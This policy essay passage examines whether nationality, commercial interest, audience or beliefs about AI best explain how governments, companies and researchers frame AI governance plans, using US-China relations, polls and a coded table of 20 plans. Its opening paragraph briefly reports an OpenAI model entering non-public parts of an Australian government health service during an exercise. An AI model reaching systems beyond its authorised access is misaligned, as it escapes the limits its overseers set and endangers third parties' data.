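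The warning channel is still mostly a promise. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, what counts as a serious incident, or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes, citing the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports Christopher LaRoche's fear that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An incident in June shows how hard it would be to set the threshold for a warning. During what was meant to be an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether to admit to an intrusion that did little harm, and Chinese officials whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

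In Shenzhen in November, the two governments issued a statement on human control of military AI. Such control could prevent a terrible accident, but a country can keep people in charge of its weapons and still improve its models as fast as it likes. Nothing else the governments agreed in 2026, including a hotline and an exchange of testing methods, limits the pace of development either, and all these measures are useful to two countries that intend to keep racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests the governments could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but thinks distrust may make even that difficult.

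### What one episode can show about nationality

Amodei's nationality and employer did not change, so they cannot explain why he changed his mind, but they may explain the limits of the change. He became willing to slow American companies down but not to sell chips to China, a position that an American chief executive with Chinese competitors would have reasons to hold. An American researcher with no company to protect might have chosen different limits, as MIRI did.

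Nationality was a poor guide to whether people supported slowing AI. Americans were on both sides, and the clearest refusal came from the American president. Nationality was a much better guide to views on the chip controls, which every Chinese official and commentator quoted opposed. Some of that agreement comes from selection, since a state newspaper chose the three experts and nobody in China could easily have published a defence of the controls. But the opposition need not reflect a distinctive view of superintelligence, because people in a country under sanctions have reason to dislike them anyway.

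Amodei offered pacing and chip controls as a package, so Beijing's answer doesn't show how it would respond to pacing alone. Finding out would take an American offer to negotiate over some of the controls, or a call for a slowdown from the head of a Chinese laboratory, followed by responses from both governments.

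## How well nationality predicts framing, compared with other explanations

Reactions to a single essay, published within a few days of each other, are a narrow test of how well nationality predicts framing. Counting the frames in the plans described earlier is a slightly broader test, because those plans span more than three years and four parts of the world.

The count covers 20 plans. Each author or government appears once, and the G77 also stands for BRICS because the two groups overlap heavily. "Seat" means the location of the author's institution, and "research" includes think tanks, universities and campaign groups. The count excludes texts with both American and Chinese signatories, such as the New Delhi declaration, because they have no single seat. It also excludes short commentaries and open letters, except for Zeng Yi's speech to the Security Council, which is included because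 so few Chinese proposals come from outside government.

| Plan | Seat | Author type | Dominant frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| *America's AI Action Plan*, White House | United States | Government | Race |
| *2028*, Anthropic | United States | Company | Race |
| Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner | United States | Company | Lead-then-negotiate |
| Report on the employees' letter, IFP | United States | Research | Lead-then-negotiate |
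| *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and co-authors | United States | Research | Shared-problem |
| Draft agreement, MIRI | United States | Research | Shared-problem |
| *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project | United States | Research | Shared-problem |
| Report on pacing, Center for American Progress | United States | Research | Shared-problem |
| Framework for frontier AI, Hassabis | Europe and Canada | Company | Shared-problem |
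| A Narrow Path, ControlAI | Europe and Canada | Research | Shared-problem |
| Network of laboratories, Bengio | Europe and Canada | Research | Shared-problem |
| International AGI project, MacAskill | Europe and Canada | Research | Lead-then-negotiate |
| *Building CERN for AI*, Centre for Future Generations | Europe and Canada | Research | Access |
| AI Continent Action Plan, European Commission | Europe and Canada | Government | Access |
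| Global AI Governance Action Plan, Chinese government | China | Government | Access |
| Remarks to the Security Council, Zeng | China | Research | Shared-problem |
| Risk framework, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Research | Shared-problem |
| Continental strategy, African Union | Global South | Government | Access |
| Geneva statement, G77 | Global South | Government | Access |
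| Joint statement, Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | Global South | Research | Access |

(Aschenbrenner counts as a company author because of his hedge fund.)

Suppose someone has to guess the frame of each plan and knows only how common the frames are. The best strategy is to guess "shared-problem" every time, which is right 9 times and wrong 11 times. If the guesser also knows the seat, the best guess for the Global South changes to "access", which is always right. "Shared-problem" remains the best guess elsewhere. It is wrong for four of the eight American plans, three of the six from Europe and Canada, and one of the three from China. That makes 8 errors instead of 11. The reduction is

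(errors without the seat − errors with it) ÷ errors without it = (11 − 8) ÷ 11 ≈ 27%.

Author type predicts framing a little better than nationality does. Guessing "access" for governments fails only for the White House, and guessing "shared-problem" for research groups fails four times out of 12. The three company authors use three different frames, so any single guess is wrong at least twice. That makes 7 errors in total, a 36% reduction in errors.

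| Version of the count | Errors without either fact | Errors with seat | Errors with author type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 plans | 11 | 8 (27% fewer) | 7 (36% fewer) |
| The 15 plans from outside government | 6 | 5 (17% fewer) | 6 (no fewer) |
| All 20, with *Superintelligence Strategy* as a race plan | 12 | 9 (25% fewer) | 8 (33% fewer) |
| All 20, with IFP's report as a shared-problem plan | 10 | 7 (30% fewer) | 6 (40% fewer) |
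| All 20, plus five more official texts from China and the Global South | 14 | 9 (36% fewer) | 7 (50% fewer) |

These figures illustrate the method on a chosen sample and are not an estimate for all plans. Changing the sample affects them much more than changing a doubtful coding. The last row adds Beijing's 2023 Initiative, the WAICO agreement, Xi's speech, the BRICS statement and the New Delhi declaration, all of which use the access frame. Adding more communiqués like these would make nationality look more important.

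Small groups also make any predictor look more accurate than it is, because the prediction for a group containing one plan is always correct. If the same 20 frames were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, knowing the seat would still reduce errors by about 14% on average, and knowing the author type by about 9%. Outside government, knowing the seat prevents only one error, which is on the one Global South text. In this sample, an author's country is therefore a weak predictor of framing, and for private authors it is close to useless.

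The framing seems so national partly because it is easy to confuse who promotes the race with what a typical American author thinks. Both race plans in the table are American, but only two of the eight American plans are race plans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", and Amadori and colleagues quote a similar judgement about the West. These judgements may well be right about who promotes the race, but they are little evidence of what most American authors think.

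### Five explanations and what they predict

Even a weak link between country and frame needs explaining, and so do the much larger differences within countries.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| National culture | A country's authors and its general public lean the same way |
| Place in the competition | Authors in the leading country want to keep the lead, while authors elsewhere want access or common rules |
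| Commercial interest | Companies choose the frame that brings them contracts, lighter rules or weaker rivals |
| Intended audience | An author's frame changes with the reader |
| Beliefs about AI | Authors who expect superintelligence soon and doubt that anyone can control it want restraint, wherever they live |

### Public opinion and the cultural explanation

Stanford researcher Graham Webster gives a cultural explanation in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. He says Americans treat the achievement of AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era, and he sees little of this in Chinese discussion. Even if he is right, the narrative alone doesn't produce a race, because someone who believes that one laboratory could transform the world might want either to be first or to stop everyone.

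The American public mostly doesn't favour racing, which suggests that being American doesn't in itself lead people to favour it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll questioned 2,140 people in late September, soon after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found similar views in February, when 63% said too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

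Americans also worry about the extreme risks. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the AP-NORC survey reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten considered it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

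This evidence doesn't show that the public supports MIRI's treaty. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". The question about speed also doesn't mention the possibility of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that did. In that poll, 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Because it includes this trade-off, the Politico question is a better test of the cultural explanation, and Americans disagreed with one another on it.

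The division may also be shifting with party politics. YouGov (2026) found in early June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump had come out against a slowdown between the two polls. The pollsters used different questions and panels, so the wider gap could be an artefact. If it is real, Republicans followed a party leader within months, much faster than a national culture changes.

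The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran the same experiment on 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

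Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| China | Leaning towards safety, but not significantly | National |
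| Britain and Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| Brazil and South Africa | Safety, somewhat less strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |

Public opinion does vary by country, but not in ways that match the plans well. Americans are among the keenest on safety, while their government talks about dominance. Chinese respondents prefer safety to innovation only weakly (a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100), while their government presents itself as the champion of common rules. Chinese respondents do care about the risks, since support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The African Union, Brazil and India frame AI mainly as a question of access, but South Africans, Brazilians and Indians all prefer safety to innovation.

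The survey questions covered workplaces, police and weapons, so the answers are indirect evidence of views on superintelligence. People in China may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. But the results rule out the simple version of the cultural explanation, in which governments and authors express what their compatriots already think.

### A country's place in the competition

Americans answer like the British and the Germans on safety, as cultural similarity would predict. On international rules, however, both Americans and Chinese differ from the British and the Germans. The United States and China both lead in AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries see less reason to accept international rules. They point out that opinion on trade and the environment also follows a country's competitive position.

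This is suggestive, but it covers only two countries. The American result is only the absence of a preference, and both countries are also large and used to making their own rules.

People from countries that are behind sometimes explain their position in just these terms. In Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025), participants in a British discussion reasoned that Britain could not outcompete China in AI, and suggested seeking a "common cause" with it on safety. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers as hoping for a world with many centres of AI, since they want to avoid the shadow of either superpower. (It adds that technology companies with customers everywhere hope for the same thing, for commercial reasons.)

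The 20 plans fit this explanation quite well. Four of the eight American plans seek a lead, either for its own sake or as the basis for a deal. Only one of the 12 others does, MacAskill's, which would give the United States a majority of the votes. No American plan uses the access frame, while six of the others do. But the shared-problem frame is almost equally common in both groups, at four of the eight American plans and five of the 12 others. So a country's place seems to have little effect on whether an author treats AI as a danger to everyone. It matters mostly among the remaining authors, who generally want a lead if they live in the leading country and access if they don't.

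This needs testing on new plans, though, because a pattern found and tested in the same 20 plans nearly always looks stronger than it is.

Another problem with explaining framing by a country's position in the AI race is that only the United States leads, so this sample can't separate the effect of leading from the effect of being American. If Chinese companies took the lead and Beijing then stopped asking for open access, position would look like the cause. The reported Chinese discussions about limiting foreign access to the best models are an early hint of that.

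Being behind also doesn't predict a single response. A follower can ask for a share, propose common rules, join the leader or try to catch up. Chinese military writers wanted to catch up, and the EU joined Pax Silica. Perceptions of who is behind complicate the explanation too. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans put China first. Those Americans might want to race harder or might want a deal, and the explanation doesn't predict which.

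### How companies sold the race in Washington

The commercial explanation has the most detailed evidence. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, identified technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest advocates of an AI arms race. Transformer's article covers nearly a decade of lobbying and draws on a longer paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

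In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The next year, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told voters the bill would let China take the lead. In its advice on the White House's 2025 plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

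The copyright request most strongly suggests that commercial interest shapes the framing. A company that feared Chinese superintelligence would have good reason to ask for chip controls and better security, but it is less clear why protecting the free world would require cheaper access to copyrighted works such as novels.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the argument these campaigns share and calls it "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules because it will then win the race and can deal with the risks afterwards. When Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, for instance, it described a global competition that policy would decide. Abiri, a law professor, asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race, without addressing whether there is one. Deregulation would help only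 if three things were true.

- A lead gained by deregulating would have to last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Safety rules would have to slow innovation a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create electric carmakers instead of killing the car industry.
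- Speed would have to add more to national security than the missing safeguards took away. Abiri replies that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and loss of control in the long term.

The third reply is the strongest, since a model that helps terrorists make a weapon is dangerous whoever built it. The first relies on percentages, but the American lead has been steadier when measured in months. The second is too optimistic about some rules. A test that can block a release, as Amodei and Hassabis propose, will cause delays whenever a model fails it. But Abiri's argument holds even if rules cause some delay, because if the lead is only about six months, a country that scraps its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage.

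Abiri finds a similar dynamic in Beijing. China's regulators published draft rules for generative AI in 2023, then dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version. They kept security assessments, compulsory filings and the demand that AI uphold "core socialist values", so the concession was fairly small. Abiri accepts that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, because Beijing deliberates in private.

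### What the lobbying does not explain

A lobbyist's motive doesn't make an argument false, and some people make this one on good grounds. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, for example, and Beijing already uses AI for repression. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Abiri says that national security and commerce are both central to the American argument. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks likewise found that security thinking among officials and policy experts largely drives the idea, and they treat commercial promotion as one of the critics' objections to it.

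The history of the chip controls supports the view that beliefs about AI, and not only commercial interests, shape how Washington sees China. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, much of the work behind the October 2022 controls came from people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. The controls cost American chipmakers sales in China, and Nvidia, the industry's most valuable supplier, calls them misguided. If commercial interests alone decided how Washington saw China, Nvidia should have had more success in opposing the controls.

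Aschenbrenner is a harder case. His hedge fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he profits if people believe him. But someone who sincerely expected a huge expansion of AI would make the same investments, so the fund is evidence of both conviction and financial interest.

Commercial interest seems to predict what a company asks for better than how it frames the problem. Nvidia and Anthropic both describe a race for America to win, but each has adapted it to its own business: Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Anthropic says it wins by withholding the best chips from China. Commercial interest is also a poor explanation of why some companies ask for restrictions on themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google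 DeepMind both said they favoured slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Rules may suit companies that are already ahead, but if commercial interest can explain demands for both less regulation and more, it doesn't predict much.

Interests can also lead people to argue against the race. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, writes about opposition to data centres and describes OpenAI's finding that people in China had used its models in influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI had an interest in publicising this because it wants more data centres. Even if the finding is accurate, it doesn't show whether local opponents of a data centre have good arguments.

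### Writing for Washington

Alexandr Wang offers a neat test of the audience explanation. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full page in the Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he was a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid to win outright would provoke sabotage. He had the same nationality and the same employer both times. The advertisement was for a new president, and the strategy was for security specialists. (Wang also had two co-authors for the strategy, who may have done some of the moderating.)

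American lobbyists talk openly about adapting to their readers. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington know they can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour regulating AI until he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for restraint in foreign policy. Hashim told the same magazine that experienced lobbyists keep bringing up China because it works. Hashim is inferring this from their behaviour, and lobbyists sometimes spend money on arguments that fail, but Andreessen's account supports the inference.

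The framing is milder in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that witnesses contrasted American values with Chinese regulation. One warned senators against adopting rules like China's. Witnesses in that setting can cite China as a reason to regulate lightly without mentioning superintelligence.

Newspaper readers have also seen AI framed as a competition for years. CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four descriptions of AI: a competition, killer robots, a gold rush and the end of work. By 2020, the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four, so most readers got company news without any geopolitics.

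American voters put human control well ahead of competition with China, so an author who wanted to please them would write about control. Framing AI as a race suits officials in Washington, especially those responsible for defence and trade. The Chinese government also adapts to its readers, emphasising seizing the lead when it addresses domestic audiences and equal rights when it addresses foreign ones.

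Framing meant for one country's audience also reaches the other's. Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" had made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. When Americans describe China as racing in order to persuade American officials, they could therefore help lead China to adopt the same framing.

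Like Anthropic, MIRI, the AI Futures Project and IFP want to persuade Washington, but they ask it for very different things. If the audience determined the frame, their plans would look much more like Anthropic's. The audience probably influences emphasis and vocabulary more than it influences what authors ask for.

### Beliefs about timelines and control

Beliefs best explain the disagreements among private authors. MIRI, the AI Futures Project, ControlAI, Bengio and Zeng work in four countries, but all think people may be unable to control a superintelligence, and all have written shared-problem plans. Amodei's move towards pacing is also evidence for this, because his beliefs about the speed of AI changed while his country and employer stayed the same.

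Lundgren and Tallberg found the same link among ordinary people. Respondents who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Whether they were on the political left or right made no difference.

Governments fit this explanation less well. According to Transformer, many people around the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Cutting off China's supply of chips follows naturally from those beliefs. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the belief that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks said that winning meant a world running on American technology. The beliefs changed and chip policy loosened, but both administrations described a race with China.

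Beliefs about control and timing matter, but so does an author's view of whether rivals would keep an agreement, perhaps as much as the author's view of the danger. Amodei took the danger seriously and still argued for a race, because he thought other countries would not stop. Beliefs about rivals are also more closely tied to nationality, since they depend on which governments an author has learned to distrust.

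Saying that people who fear loss of control write plans about loss of control is nearly circular, because a frame is partly an account of the main danger. A fair test would measure beliefs separately, by asking authors for probabilities and dates before anyone reads their plans. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a similar survey of American and Chinese AI experts on what the risks are and how to address them. Its authors expect contradictory answers with no clear majority, but think the survey could reveal unexpected agreement across borders. The survey would also show whether Chinese experts who fear loss of control are as rare as their published plans suggest.

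Someone who spends years at an AI company may come to expect rapid progress because of what they see there, or because colleagues who expected slow progress left. Employer and belief are then parts of the same explanation, and counting published plans cannot separate their effects.

### Who gets into the sample

The count included only plans available in English, which distorts the comparison most for China. The Chinese government translates its official proposals because it wants foreigners to read them. Nobody has the same reason to translate an essay by an unknown engineer, and an author who disagrees with the government may never publish one. Both effects make Chinese opinion look more uniform and more official than it is. The count probably misses some Chinese race plans as well as some shared-problem ones, since the military writers who worried about catching up were writing in Chinese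 for each other.

People who write transition plans also differ from their compatriots. Nearly all of them have high incomes, higher education and professional jobs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in this group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did.

Funding affects who can spend a year writing a transition plan. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both CSET and RAND. People who had worked at CSET helped design the chip controls, and Amodei took his entente from a RAND draft. The same foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of the race story and discloses the connection, so its grants have not imposed a single frame. But they have helped make Washington's argument about China much longer and better documented than any in Brasília or Jakarta, which is one reason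 the United States has so many plans.

Migration could make authors' views differ by the country where they work, even if they don't differ by the country they come from. Suppose two countries each have 100 potential authors, 20 of whom fear loss of control. If ten of the worried authors in one country move to the other to work on AI, the second country will have 30 worried authors out of 110, or 27%, and the first will have 10 out of 90, or 11%. People who take superintelligence seriously have good reason to move to California, where companies are trying to build it, so some of this has probably happened. Nobody seems to have measured how much, which would require tracking authors from before they moved.

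Classifying papers by an author's employer can be misleading. Abiri teaches at Peking University, so this method would count *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as Chinese and wrongly treat its criticism of Washington as a Chinese view of the AI race. But Abiri also has affiliations at Yale and in Singapore, writes in English, and is mainly concerned with American politics.
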